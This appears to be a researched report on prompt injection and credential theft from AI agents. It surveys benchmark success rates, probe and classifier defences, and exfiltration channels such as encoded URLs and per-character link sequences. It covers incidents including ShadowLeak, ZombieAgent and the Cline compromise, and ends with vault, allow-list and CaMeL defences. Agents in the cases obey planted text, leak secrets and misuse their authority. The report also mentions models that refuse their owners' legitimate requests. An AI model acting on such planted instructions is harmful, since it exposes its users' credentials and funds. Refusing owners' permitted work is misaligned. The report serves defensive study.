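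Real attempts are not independent, and the formula often overstates the danger. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Using the 4.7% rate, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is fairly close, and 99% for 100, which is far too high. VentureBeat gives the same figures but attributes them to coding tasks, whereas The Decoder describes a general benchmark. In either case, the attacker was an adaptive program.

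The gap most likely exists because some targets are much harder than others. If half of all targets never fail and the other half fail in 2% of attempts, the average failure rate is 1%. But 100 attempts on a randomly chosen target have only a 43% chance of succeeding at least once, because no number of attempts would work on half the targets.

The competition shows the same pattern. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, or roughly 324 for each of the 37 scored scenarios if spread evenly. At a 0.5% success rate per attempt, the formula predicts at least one successful attack in about 30 scenarios, but attacks succeeded in only 13. Participants probably concentrated on some scenarios, which would explain part of the difference.

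An attacker who learns from each reply is more likely to succeed on the hundredth attempt than on the first, so a success rate measured on first attempts understates the danger. In the competition, successes against several models came faster after a few thousand attempts, possibly because participants had found an attack that worked and were reusing it.

Attempts also aren't independent when an attacker sends one text to many people who use the same model. Dziemian and colleagues found that when they repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attacker can therefore make thousands of attempts on his own copy of an agent, where nobody will notice the failures, and send out only the text that works. For the person who receives that text, the relevant success rate is at least 50%, rather than the model's average of 0.5%.

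Defenders can also take advantage of repeated attempts. A service that blocks an account after a few suspicious messages may stop the attacker before an attempt succeeds. But this works only if the service recognises the failed attempts and can link them to one person.

### Training against attacks

Developers train models to prioritize higher-ranking roles by showing them examples in which a tool result conflicts with the user's request. Rall and colleagues credit this training for the strong results of OpenAI's models in their test. None of the 1,068 attacks on one of these models, gpt-oss-120b, succeeded. Ye and colleagues attacked the same model with forged reasoning, which worked on more than 80% of their harmful chat requests. The tests measured different things, but the contrast suggests that the model had learned to resist old attacks without learning a general rule about who may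 give it orders.

Training models to resist prompt injection has had mixed results. It worked well in the ElizaOS research, but the test attacks resembled the training examples. In the competition, Dziemian and colleagues found the open-weight models generally less robust than the Claude and GPT families. The open-weight models included Meta's SecAlign-70B, which is named after a method of training models against prompt injection. Larger or more capable models aren't reliably more resistant either. Rall and colleagues saw no clear link between size and resistance, and Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak, statistically insignificant link between resistance and scores on difficult science questions.

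A model that learns to distrust every request to upload a file will also sometimes refuse its owner, even when the owner has a good reason to upload one. Ye and colleagues add that greater suspicion shifts control from the person to the model's judgement about what to allow.

Published defences look better than they are when researchers test them only on attacks that existed before the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues instead let attackers adapt to each defence. Dziemian and colleagues cite the paper as showing that such attacks easily get past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%. Ye and colleagues cite it as showing that people and adaptive programs achieved attack success rates approaching 100% against systems with near-perfect benchmark scores.

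That finding is a reason for caution about Opus 5's 2.0%, which seems to come from prepared attacks. Gray Swan also shares the competition attacks on each model with its developer, who can use them to improve the model. If the benchmark's attacks are similar, part of the improvement may come from familiarity with such attacks. The same caution applies to the tracker's figures unless its attackers can respond to the model.

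### Classifiers and probes

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add a classifier that checks its inputs or outputs. VentureBeat reports that Meta's classifier, combined with a second model that audits the agent's behaviour, cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75% on AgentDojo, an older public benchmark. Anthropic's safeguards helped much less for Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface, reducing the success rate over 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

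Some newer detectors read the model's activations instead of its text. They might catch an attack that is encoded to get past an ordinary filter, and they can raise an alarm before the model writes anything. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) describes a prototype for detecting credential extraction that combines an activation probe with two other methods.

The probe first learns what the model's activations look like during ordinary requests, then measures how far a new request departs from that pattern. It reads the activations at the end of the prompt, after both the credential and the attacker's text. Activations read at the credential would miss an attack that comes later, because these models process text in order and the activations at one point can't reflect what follows. On Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, the probe scored 0.998 on a measure where 1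 means perfect separation of attacks from ordinary requests and 0.5 is no better than chance. Searching the output for the credential scored 0.73.

The second method plants false credentials, known as honeytokens, beside the real ones and raises an alarm if one appears in the output. With k false credentials and m real ones, an attacker who picks one at random triggers the alarm with probability

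k/(m + k) × (1 − β),

where β is the chance that the detector misses a leaked honeytoken. With four false credentials, one real one and a β of 1%, the probability is about 79%. It can fall to zero if the attacker can tell which credential is real, for example because the context window links it to a particular service.

The third method adds up small leaks over a conversation, since an attacker could ask for one character at a time. In 50 artificial conversations, it detected 90% of the attacks, while a classifier that checked each reply separately detected 12%. It tended to miss attacks in short conversations, where the leak ended before the total reached the detection threshold.

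The full prototype detected 94% of single-turn attacks and raised false alarms on 1.8% of ordinary requests. That false-alarm rate is a problem when attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, the system raises about 180 false alarms for each attack, and reviewers may soon start ignoring the alarms.

Chauhan and Revankar also acknowledge that the probe needs access to activations, which companies that offer a model only as an online service do not usually provide. Without that access, detection fell to 71%. They say they have not tested whether a probe trained on one model works on another, and that they wrote the multi-turn test themselves. They call for independent replication because scores this high in a controlled test can come from flaws in the data.

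The prototype's most serious gap is that it does not cover credentials that leave in the inputs to a tool, which the researchers call a severe blind spot. In the Wikipedia test, the agent tried to send the secrets file through such a call. The prototype also looks for access to a credential, so it has little to detect when an attacker gets an agent to misuse its own authority, as with the order to move DRB from Grok's wallet, which contained no secret.

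Developers increasingly combine these methods. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny, who says that attacks on Opus 5 succeed about 0% of the time when Anthropic combines the model's training with injection probes and Claude Code's auto mode. The 720 failed attempts by Trajectory Labs support his claim, but only for the attacks it tried. Combining layers should help most when they fail on different attacks, and adds little when the same unfamiliar wording gets past both the training and the probe.

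### Whether better models can solve the problem

David C, writing for the National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, doubted that developers could ever eliminate prompt injection. That same month, OpenAI said the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Their reason is that a model that reads instructions and data in one sequence can always, in principle, mistake one for the other. The role-confusion study supports this with measurements from inside several models.

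Falling success rates give some reason for optimism. The share of attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 to 2.0% on Opus 5. TechFeed reports that Anthropic had already retired an earlier benchmark because Claude models resisted nearly all of its attacks. Google's progress is perhaps more striking. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable model in the competition, and when the researchers reran the successful attacks, 45% worked on it but only 16% worked on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 4 Argon now leads Gray Swan's tracker. Changes this large suggest that developers who prioritize resistance can make models much harder to attack without a new kind of model.

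Progress has been uneven, though. In Anthropic's test, GPT-5.6 Sol had a failure rate of 20.0%, barely better than GPT-5.5's 20.8%. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model that anyone can download and connect to a mailbox or a wallet, failed 94.3% of the time within 15 attacks.

The two positions are compatible, because a success rate can keep falling without reaching zero. The optimists and pessimists disagree more about whether the rates would stay low against an attacker with a new idea. Ye and colleagues suggest using their probes to check whether a defence changes how a model represents the source of a text or only teaches it to recognise more attacks. Probes that consistently identified planted commands as tool output, however the attacker worded them, would be much better evidence for the optimists than another low benchmark score. So far the pessimists have the stronger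 case, since adaptive attackers have repeatedly beaten defences that seemed nearly perfect.

Even a low success rate can make an attack worthwhile. In Anthropic's test of Opus 5, an attacker had a 2.0% chance of success within 15 attempts. At that rate, attacking a $174,000 wallet that strangers can reach by posting would yield about $3,500 on average, before any loss on selling the crypto tokens, and the attempts would cost almost nothing. Payment limits enforced outside the model would reduce that gain even if the model never improved.

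## How a stolen secret leaves, and the thefts on record

To steal a credential, an attacker must get the model to follow his instructions and get the secret from the agent to somewhere he can read it. The secret usually leaves through an ordinary feature of the product, such as the ability to open a web page.

### Ways out of an agent

When an agent opens a web page, it sends the page's address to the site's server, including the part after the site's name. If planted text leads the agent to open an address on an attacker's site with a password added to the end, the attacker can read the password in his server's log, whatever page comes back. A tool that only fetches pages can therefore send secrets out, even though it may look read-only to its developer.

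An image link can also send a secret to an attacker. Chat windows often load images without the user clicking anything. If the model's reply includes an image link that points to the attacker's server and contains the secret, the user's browser sends the secret there when it tries to load the image.

Coding agents can also leak a secret by publishing it. Many of them post comments and save code on GitHub, where an attacker can read any public comment. The attacker doesn't need his own server to receive the secret, and a company that blocks requests to unfamiliar sites will probably still allow GitHub because its programmers use it.

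An agent that sends messages can leak a secret more directly. For example, a mail assistant can put a key in a reply. Software that searches outgoing text for keys may miss one in a screenshot, because the key is then part of an image.

An agent that can run commands is the hardest to contain. One command can download and start a program that finds the secret and sends it away. The secret never enters the model's context window, so a filter on the model's output can't catch it.

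### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

In 2025 the security company Radware found that ChatGPT's Deep Research agent could leak a user's email through the web addresses it opened. Deep Research reads sources and writes reports, and users can connect it to Gmail. In the test described in *ShadowLeak*, Radware's researchers sent an email with hidden instructions to a mailbox that also held a message with an employee's name and address. When the user asked Deep Research to go through the day's mail, the agent read both messages, added the employee's details to a web address that the researchers controlled, and opened it.

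Early versions of the email failed. The agent recognised plain requests as malicious, and it searched the web for the suspicious address instead of opening it. The version that worked told the agent to encode the details first, on the pretext of protecting them, so the software that carried out the request received only a harmless-looking string. Radware reports a 100% success rate in repeated tests but doesn't say how many it ran.

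The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own network and computers could not have seen it. Earlier attacks had mostly used images, which load on the user's device, and OpenAI already restricted the sites that images could come from. Radware found no comparable restriction on the pages the agent could open. The test took personal details, not a credential, but Radware's summary of *ShadowLeak* (2025) lists credentials among what an attacker could obtain.

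Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* (2026), OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from altering links, so it could open an address only exactly as given, even when told to add something to it.

Radware's *ZombieAgent*, published in January 2026, describes how the researchers got around this rule. Their email supplied a separate ready-made link for each letter and digit, plus one for a space. ChatGPT spelled out the stolen text by opening the matching links in order, and the researchers could read the text from the sequence of visits. ChatGPT never altered a link, so it never broke the rule. To keep the characters in order, the researchers also made a separate set of links for each position in a block of text, so a block of ten characters needed 360 links, not counting those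 for spaces.

The researchers reported the vulnerability on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, 81 days later. TechRadar noted in *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* that Radware did not explain the fix. It's therefore unclear whether OpenAI closed the general gap or only this version of it.

Radware found a second rule with a similar weakness. ChatGPT could not use its long-term memory in a chat after it had used a connected service such as Gmail, but it could use a connected service after using its memory. The researchers gave it a file that planted an instruction in its memory to read a particular email from the attacker whenever the user wrote something. After one upload, the leak repeated in later chats. Tenable, another security company, reported ways past ChatGPT's safety features that could expose memories and chat history.

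### The capacity of a narrow channel

OpenAI's rule controlled the form of each request but not the choice between requests, and a choice can carry information. Take an API key of 40 random characters, each a capital letter, a small letter or a digit. With 62 possibilities per character, the key holds

40 × log₂ 62 ≈ 238.2 bits,

where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. If the agent picks one of k links, each request conveys at most log₂ k bits. The attacker needs at least 238.2/log₂ k requests, rounded up.

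| Links to choose from | Bits per request | Requests for the whole key |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 239 |
| 16 | 4 | 60 |
| 62 (one per character) | 5.95 | 40 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 24 |
| 3,844 (one per pair of characters) | 11.9 | 20 |

A defender who cut the choice from 62 links to two would make the theft take six times as long but would not prevent it. Even a single link could leak the key if the attacker can see whether the agent opens it at each of a series of set times.

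Radware's version would not have copied such a key correctly, because it converted capital letters to lowercase. A name is still readable in lowercase, but about 34 of the key's 40 characters are likely to be letters, and losing their case would leave more than 10 billion possible keys. An attacker who wanted keys would also need links for capital letters. With a separate set for each of the 40 positions, that comes to 2,480 links. A short program could easily write them, though so many links would be unusual in an email.

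Slowing the leak can help if the credential expires before the attacker has all of it. At one request every two minutes, the theft takes 80 minutes, so an access token that lasts an hour would expire first. The same limit does little to protect an API key that works for years. A slow leak also gives the defender more time to notice that an agent is visiting dozens of nearly identical addresses. But stealing a six-digit login code takes only six requests, so the attacker could have it within seconds if nothing limits the agent's speed.

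### Demonstrations

Researchers have extracted credentials from several other agents in tests. Matvey Kukuy, the chief executive of Archestra AI, emailed an instruction to an OpenClaw agent and asked it to check its mail. According to Rekt's *Frankenclaw*, he had a private key from the agent's computer within five minutes. IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents’ security flaws* reports that Okta, which sells login management software, also got a secret out of OpenClaw. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a test by LayerX, a browser security company.

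A researcher known as RyotaK, of GMO Flatt Security, attacked the Claude Code GitHub Action, which lets Anthropic's coding agent respond to activity in a software project. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* describes the attack. None of the four reports mentions a victim.

| Test | Entry point | Credential | Exit | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
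| Kukuy, OpenClaw | Email | Private key | Unclear | None reported |
| Okta, OpenClaw | The user's own Telegram account, already in the attacker's hands | OAuth access token | Screenshot sent to Telegram | None reported; Okta advises narrower access |
| LayerX, six AI browsers and plug-ins | Web page | SSH credentials, used to log in to other computers | Copied text sent to the attacker | OpenAI fixed its browser; other responses varied |
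| RyotaK, Claude Code GitHub Action | GitHub issue | Credentials that lead to write access to a project | Public comment or run summary | Anthropic fixed the main flaw within four days |

Kukuy's test is the simplest example of the attack, since a stranger needs only an email address to start it. The test is also poorly documented. Rekt, whose writers are anonymous, lists his three steps but doesn't say what the key opened. It could have been the key to a crypto wallet or a key for logging in to another computer.

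Okta's test began at a much later stage of an attack. The attacker already controlled the Telegram account through which the user gave the agent orders, so the attacker's messages appeared to come from the user. The team first persuaded the agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, that the user understood the risks. It then had the agent display the access token on the computer's screen, where someone using Telegram could not see it. Next the team reset the agent, which erased its memory of these steps, and asked for a screenshot, which the agent sent. A model that protects a secret because of the earlier conversation may stop protecting it once that conversation is gone.

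LayerX built a web page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers. Once an agent accepted that ordinary rules didn't apply in the game, the next instruction was to open another page and copy the text there. That page redirected the browser to the victim's work project on GitHub. The victim was already logged in, so GitHub showed the agent a file containing a credential, which the attacker then extracted.

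All six products failed the test, though the file was harmless and LayerX had placed it there. LayerX says that OpenAI fixed the problem in its Atlas browser, Perplexity closed the report without acting, three smaller companies did not reply, and Anthropic's attempted fix failed. Anthropic's later browser tests of Opus 5 don't show whether this attack still works.

The Claude Code GitHub Action was supposed to respond only to people with permission to change the project, but it also responded to any account whose name ended in a bot label, which anyone can register. RyotaK opened an issue (a bug report or request on GitHub) that looked like an error message. Claude followed the instructions in it, read the environment variables, and posted them in the issue. With those values, an attacker could have obtained an access token to change the project's code. Anthropic's own project for the action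 had the same flaw, so he could have altered software that thousands of other projects use.

Some projects were exposed even without the bot trick because they had copied an Anthropic example that let anyone trigger the agent. Anthropic's documentation already warned that this setting was risky. RyotaK reported the main flaw in January 2026, and Anthropic paid him $4,800. He says he has found about 50 ways around Claude Code's permission system.

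Aikido, another security company, demonstrated a similar attack on automated GitHub workflows in a private test without real access tokens, and Google fixed its Gemini CLI coding agent in response. In *Copilot or Coconspirator*, security researcher Adnan Khan describes a less direct method. He hid an instruction in a feature request, and GitHub's Copilot agent added a security flaw that an attacker could later exploit. The person who assigned the request to Copilot could not see the instruction.

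### Attempts in the wild

In April 2026 the security company Forcepoint reported ten instructions it had found on public web pages, planted for AI agents to read. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes several. Some were fairly harmless, such as one that told agents to credit a named consultant and recommend his services. Another told coding agents to delete files.

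One of the ten asked for the agent's secret API key. It also told the agent not to reveal "the flag", the term in hacking contests for the hidden string that players have to find, so the text may come from a training exercise. A payment instruction looks more clearly criminal, because it gave a PayPal link, an amount of $5,000 and every step of the transaction. An agent that obeyed it would have used its own authority to make the payment, without revealing a credential to the attacker. The magazine reports no victims of any of the ten.

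*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection by August. This shows that criminals were interested in the method, but it is weaker evidence than an actual theft.

Rekt also reports that Intruder, a security company, had seen credential theft and prompt injection against OpenClaw agents exposed to the internet. The injections may not have caused the thefts. Another researcher had counted between 900 and 1,900 OpenClaw control panels that anyone could open without a password, and some displayed API keys, which a thief could copy without using prompt injection.

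### The Cline compromise

On 17 February 2026 someone used a stolen access token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source coding agent, on npm. Cline has confirmed the theft. The evidence that it began with prompt injection is strong but circumstantial.

In December 2025, Cline started using Claude to sort the issues that people filed on its GitHub project. Anyone with a GitHub account could file one, and Claude could run commands while it read them. Khan discovered the danger and describes it in *Clinejection* (2026). The software pasted each issue's title straight into Claude's instructions, so an attacker could use a title to tell Claude to install any package they chose. Khan tried this on a copy of the project, and Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instruction every time.

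In Gray Swan's competition, attacks on the same model succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts. Cline's design probably explains much of the difference. The planted text appeared in the middle of the developer's own prompt, where genuine instructions normally appear, rather than in a tool result. The request was also routine for a coding agent. The harmful code was inside the package, which started running before Claude could inspect it.

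Cline had limited Claude to read-only access to the code, and the only valuable secret Claude could reach directly was an API key for Anthropic's service. The weak point was GitHub's cache, a store of downloaded files that a project's automated jobs share to save time. As Willison explains, Cline's issue-sorting job and its nightly release job kept their packages in the cache under the same name. An attacker who could run code in the issue-sorting job could fill the cache with junk until GitHub discarded the genuine files, then replace them with altered ones. The release job would load the altered files that night and run them with access to the publishing credentials.

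There were three such credentials, one for npm and two for the marketplaces that distribute Cline's extension for code editors. Cline used them to publish nightly test versions, but they also worked for regular releases.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026. He tried several more times to reach the company, got no answer, and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the issue-sorting job within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token. Cline's Saoud Rizwan explains in *Post-mortem* (2026) that the company checked a management page that showed no active tokens because the exposed one wasn't listed there.

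The next day Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to hold working Cline credentials. He passed this on to Cline, which replied that it had revoked them all. Six days later, the attacker used the npm token.

The best public evidence of how the attacker got in comes from an investigation Michael Bargury carried out with an AI tool. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), he describes an issue that he recovered from GH Archive, a public record of activity on GitHub. An account called glthub-actions, with a small L in place of the first i in "github", opened the issue on 28 January. The title was an instruction to Claude to install a package from that account's copy of Cline. About five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed the title to "user error". Bargury concludes that the attacker found the method in Khan's test copy of the project,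 which had been public.

A few days later, between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly release job failed in an unusual way. Khan recognised the failures as traces of a cache-tampering tool he had written and published. The planted title, followed by these failures, matched the sequence of the attack he had described.

However, no public record shows the npm token leaving. Bargury found an address in the account's other code that could receive stolen data, so the release job probably sent the token out in a web request. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the exact method. Rizwan describes the injection only as something an attacker "could" do, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* uses the word "reportedly".

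It is less certain that the same person planted the title and published the package. In his report, Bargury attributes both to the account glthub-actions with high confidence, but his working notes, in mbgsec's *Claude Code transcript* (2026), leave open the possibility that someone else may have obtained the token. He thinks the account belonged to a bug hunter, partly because it had probed a test project set up by another company, New Relic, a day earlier.

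The unauthorised version was identical to the previous one except that it also installed OpenClaw, which reached about 4,000 systems in eight hours, according to The Next Web. A researcher at Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that the overall impact was low because the package didn't start the background service OpenClaw needs. Cline found no sign that anyone had taken users' data.

The attacker could instead have used the same access token to publish a credential-stealing program. The marketplace credentials were more dangerous, because Cline's extension has been installed more than 5 million times and many copies update automatically. Cline checked every release from the period and found no unauthorised version of the extension.

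Cline has since removed the issue-sorting agent and stopped its release jobs from using the cache. It no longer stores a long-lived npm token, and GitHub instead confirms the identity of each release job as it runs. After revoking a credential, Cline now tests whether it still works. That test alone would have prevented the February release, despite the flaw and the theft.

### Other thefts from build pipelines

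Attackers have stolen access tokens from software projects' automated workflows without prompt injection. In late February 2026, a bot called HackerBot-Claw searched GitHub for badly configured workflows. InfoQ (2026) reports that it spent 18 hours refining an attack on awesome-go, a software project whose workflow ran code submitted by outsiders. The bot obtained an access token that let it change the project.

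It did more damage to Trivy, a widely used security scanner. Nineteen minutes after a malicious command ran in one of Trivy's jobs, the attacker used a stolen access token to change the project. The attacker made it private, deleted 178 releases, and published a suspicious extension for a code editor. At Microsoft and Datadog, the bot hid commands in the names of branches and files, which the workflows then ran. Datadog had fixes in place within nine hours.

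According to The Next Web, the bot tried prompt injection once, planting instructions in a configuration file for a Claude-based reviewer, but the reviewer recognised the attack and refused. The bot was an AI agent, but it got its access tokens through flaws that a person could have used the same way. These thefts are good evidence that attackers target publishing credentials, but not that models are easy to fool. Counting them as prompt injection would overstate how well that method worked.

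### What the record leaves out

Security companies with products to sell carried out most of the demonstrations. Radware, for example, ends its account of ShadowLeak by inviting readers to try its protection for agents. Such companies have more reason to publish an attack that worked than to report how many products resisted it. The demonstrations are therefore a poor basis for estimating how often such attacks succeed.

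They are better evidence that particular flaws existed, especially where the company responsible had an interest in denying them. OpenAI fixed both of the ChatGPT flaws that Radware reported, and Anthropic paid RyotaK for the flaw he reported. Kukuy's test has no comparable confirmation, and LayerX is the only source for how vendors responded to its test.

Real thefts are probably missing from the record too. Copying a key leaves the original in place, so the owner may notice nothing until someone uses the copy. Even then, the owner may not be able to tell how the key leaked, since in an attack like ShadowLeak the request that carries it out never passes through the owner's computer. A company that does find out may prefer to replace the key without disclosing the theft.

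The Cline case is well documented largely because Cline is developed in public. Anyone can see a new release on npm, and GH Archive had kept the title that the attacker tried to erase. Private mailboxes have no comparable public archive, so the best-documented theft may come from open-source software mainly because evidence survives there, rather than because attackers steal from those agents most often.

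Records can also overstate the problem. OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), a database entry with an AI-generated summary, claims that data thefts occurred before OpenAI fixed the flaw. Radware describes only its own tests, so an incident count based on that database would include a theft for which Radware gives no evidence.

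## Keeping keys and permissions outside the model

A developer can store a credential where the agent can't read it and still let the agent use the service. This prevents most credential extraction, but an attacker can still trick the agent into misusing its access, so the developer also needs to limit what the agent may do with each service.

### How a credential vault works

A credential vault stores secrets outside the model and attaches them to approved requests. Kenney and colleagues describe one called Corvic Security Vault. Suppose a coding agent has to list the open bug reports in a GitHub project. Before the agent starts, its owner stores a GitHub access token in the vault, along with GitHub's address and where the token belongs in a request. The agent gets the name of this record, which Kenney and colleagues call a connector, but not the token.

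The agent writes a request for the bug reports and names the connector. The agent's code runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment, and every request leaves through a trusted component that the agent can't inspect. If the request is going to GitHub's stored address, this component adds the token and sends it on. GitHub checks the token and returns the bug reports, which enter the context window without the token. If planted text leads the agent to send the same request to an attacker's site, the component sends it without the token.

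Many developers work without a vault. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that many agent frameworks guide developers to keep API keys in unencrypted environment variables.

### The 16-probe test

On 27 September 2026, Kenney and colleagues ran two tests of the vault from inside the sandbox. One used a GitHub connector, and the other used a connector for FRED, the economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. They set the expected result of each probe in advance.

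With the GitHub connector, a request for the account's details succeeded even though the code contained no token. This check mattered because a sandbox with no internet access would also have leaked nothing. Across the two tests, the researchers looked for credentials in the environment variables and in 12 places where programs often keep them, and found none. They sent requests to three services that repeat back whatever they receive, and none returned a key. OpenAI's service, which should never receive a GitHub token, returned a missing-authentication error. Two addresses from which programs on cloud computers can often fetch credentials did not respond. All 16 probes gave the expected result.

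The FRED connector did not work because the vault sent the key in a header, a labelled line that accompanies a request, but FRED requires it in the web address. FRED returned an error stating that the key was missing. Nothing leaked, and the researchers scored whether a connector worked separately from whether it was secure, so this failure does not count against the 16. But it leaves only one working connector as evidence that the vault sends a key to the right place and nowhere else.

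Kenney and colleagues tested their own company's product in what they describe as a small study. They did not test what happens when an approved site redirects a request to another address, or when an attacker has taken over an approved site. Their probes also included no prompt injection, and they say that running an established injection benchmark against the vault would be the most valuable next step.

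They also scored eight threats with and without the vault, multiplying likelihood by impact, each on a scale of 1 to 5. With the vault, the score for sending a credential to the wrong site fell from 20 to 4, indirect prompt injection from 25 to 12, and over-broad permission only from 20 to 15. The 12 is a judgement and does not mean that attacks become half as common. It may be too low, since the vault removes one thing an attacker could steal but does not make the agent less likely to follow the attacker's text.

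### What a vault leaves open

Suppose the GitHub connector also lets the coding agent post comments, and an attacker plants a bug report with instructions to copy a private file into a public comment. The agent names the connector and sends the request to GitHub. The vault attaches the token because the address is correct, and GitHub publishes the comment because the token is valid. The attacker can now read the file without ever getting the token. Checking the address doesn't prevent this attack because the attacker wants the request to go to GitHub.

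A vault also protects only the secrets stored in it, and not, for example, a password-reset message in a mailbox.

Some designs hide the key and also restrict the requests the agent can make with it. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a vault that gives the agent a temporary handle for a particular kind of action. A handle for reading bug reports, for example, would not let the agent post a comment. The handle works only in the current session. It can restrict the agent to a specific site, page, type of request and format for the request's contents. It can also limit the number of uses and expire after a set time. The vault's policy can require extra approval as well.

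In the test, prompts asking for an API key succeeded every time against two systems that gave the agent the key directly, and never against CapSeal. CapSeal added about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request, so speed is not much of an objection. The test could not show whether CapSeal's restrictions helped prevent misuse of a credential, because prompts to use one on a forbidden site or for a forbidden command failed every time against all three systems.

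### Narrower permissions

The most direct way to limit an agent's borrowed authority is to give it fewer permissions. Kenney and colleagues recommend separate credentials for reading and writing, and individual users' credentials rather than shared administrator credentials. If a mail assistant's access token covers reading but not sending, the mail server will reject a request to forward an invoice, even if a planted email led the model to make it. The drawback is that the owner has to send every reply himself.

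CryptoSlate suggests a similar division for trading agents. In read mode, an agent could compare crypto tokens and propose trades. To place an order, it would need write mode, with a fresh confirmation from the user, a limit on the order's size and an approved exchange or recipient.

Giving credentials short lifetimes mainly makes a stolen copy less useful. If an attacker instead borrows the agent's authority, a short lifetime helps only if the permission ends with the task. With a CapSeal handle that allows one request, for example, the attacker has to get text into the context window before the handle is used, and can do only what the handle covers. Limiting permissions this way requires somebody to set them for each task or write a policy that does so automatically.

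### Fixed rules on recipients and amounts

A payment agent needs permission to pay, but its developer can have ordinary code check each payment before the wallet signs it. CryptoSlate recommends that this code, not the model, decide whether the recipient, crypto token, blockchain, amount and timing are allowed. An attacker may persuade the model that his address belongs to a supplier, but the code only checks whether the address is on a list of allowed recipients.

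Such a check must rely on facts that the attacker can't write. Amit (2026), in *From Recon to Free Flights*, illustrates this with a fictional travel agent called Varda, which may issue a ticket only after a successful payment. An attacker puts a forged payment result into the conversation, and Varda accepts it as proof of payment. Amit recommends that the booking system look up the transaction in its own database. The attack is invented, and Amit works for Akamai, which sells security services, but the advice is sound for any agent that handles money.

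A spending cap limits the loss even if nobody recognises the attack. If a wallet holds W dollars, the cap is c dollars a day and the attacker gets d daily allowances before somebody stops him, he can take at most

min(W, c × d).

With a $1,000 daily cap, an attacker who gets three allowances takes at most $3,000. If the cap resets at midnight, he can take $1,000 just before and another $1,000 just after. A limit on any 24-hour period prevents this. A cap does little against harm that takes only one cheap action, such as deleting a project or publishing a malicious release.

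The agent also must not be able to change these rules. Otherwise, planted text could lead it to add a recipient or raise its cap before it makes the payment.

### Allow-lists for outbound traffic

An outbound allow-list names the sites an agent may contact, and software outside the model blocks the rest. Such a list would have stopped Radware's ShadowLeak attack, because ChatGPT could not have opened an address on the researchers' server. Kenney and colleagues add that the software must control redirects, or an approved site could send the agent's data to a site that isn't on the list.

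A list of approved sites gives weak protection when an attacker can read what the agent sends to one of them. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of planted text that leads an agent with permission to send email to include confidential data in a plausible message. Coding agents have the same problem with GitHub. The developer has to restrict whom an agent may email, or which projects it may comment on, as well as which sites it may contact.

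How much a short list of permitted sites hinders an agent depends heavily on the job. An agent that copies invoices into one accounting system needs few sites, so the list hardly affects it. ChatGPT's Deep Research is meant to find sources its user doesn't know about, and a short list would defeat that purpose.

### Human confirmation

A person can catch problems that nobody wrote a rule for, such as a familiar supplier asking for payment to an odd address. Kenney and colleagues would require a person to approve transfers, deletions, public releases, permission changes, bulk exports and a few other consequential actions.

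But each request for approval takes some of the person's attention. If an agent asks 40 times a day and one request in 10,000 is malicious, the person will see an attack about once every 250 days, after approving thousands of harmless requests. By then the person may well have stopped reading the requests, as most developers in Anthropic's study apparently had when they let a dangerous command through. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) notes that even careful people slip, and mentions Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing attack when he was jet-lagged.

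Asking less often should therefore make each confirmation more useful. A wallet could pay known recipients small amounts automatically and ask only about new recipients or large sums. The user also needs to see what they are approving. CryptoSlate suggests that the agent draft the transaction and a separate wallet program handle the approval. That program can display the recipient and amount from the transaction itself, while an agent that has followed planted text may misdescribe the payment.

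### How CaMeL separates plans from data

A list of approved recipients doesn't help much when the mail assistant has to write to someone whose address it has just found in an email. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proposes CaMeL, a system that deals with this by tracking where the address came from.

CaMeL builds on a two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model plans the work and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Willison explains that his design had a flaw. If the quarantined model extracts a recipient's address from an email planted by an attacker, the attacker can make it return the attacker's own address. The privileged model then sends the document to the attacker, even though its plan was legitimate.

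CaMeL adds an interpreter, ordinary software that runs the plan and checks each step. In one of Willison's examples, a user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send Bob a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The privileged model receives only this request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, gives it to the quarantined model to extract the address, and sends the reminder to that address.

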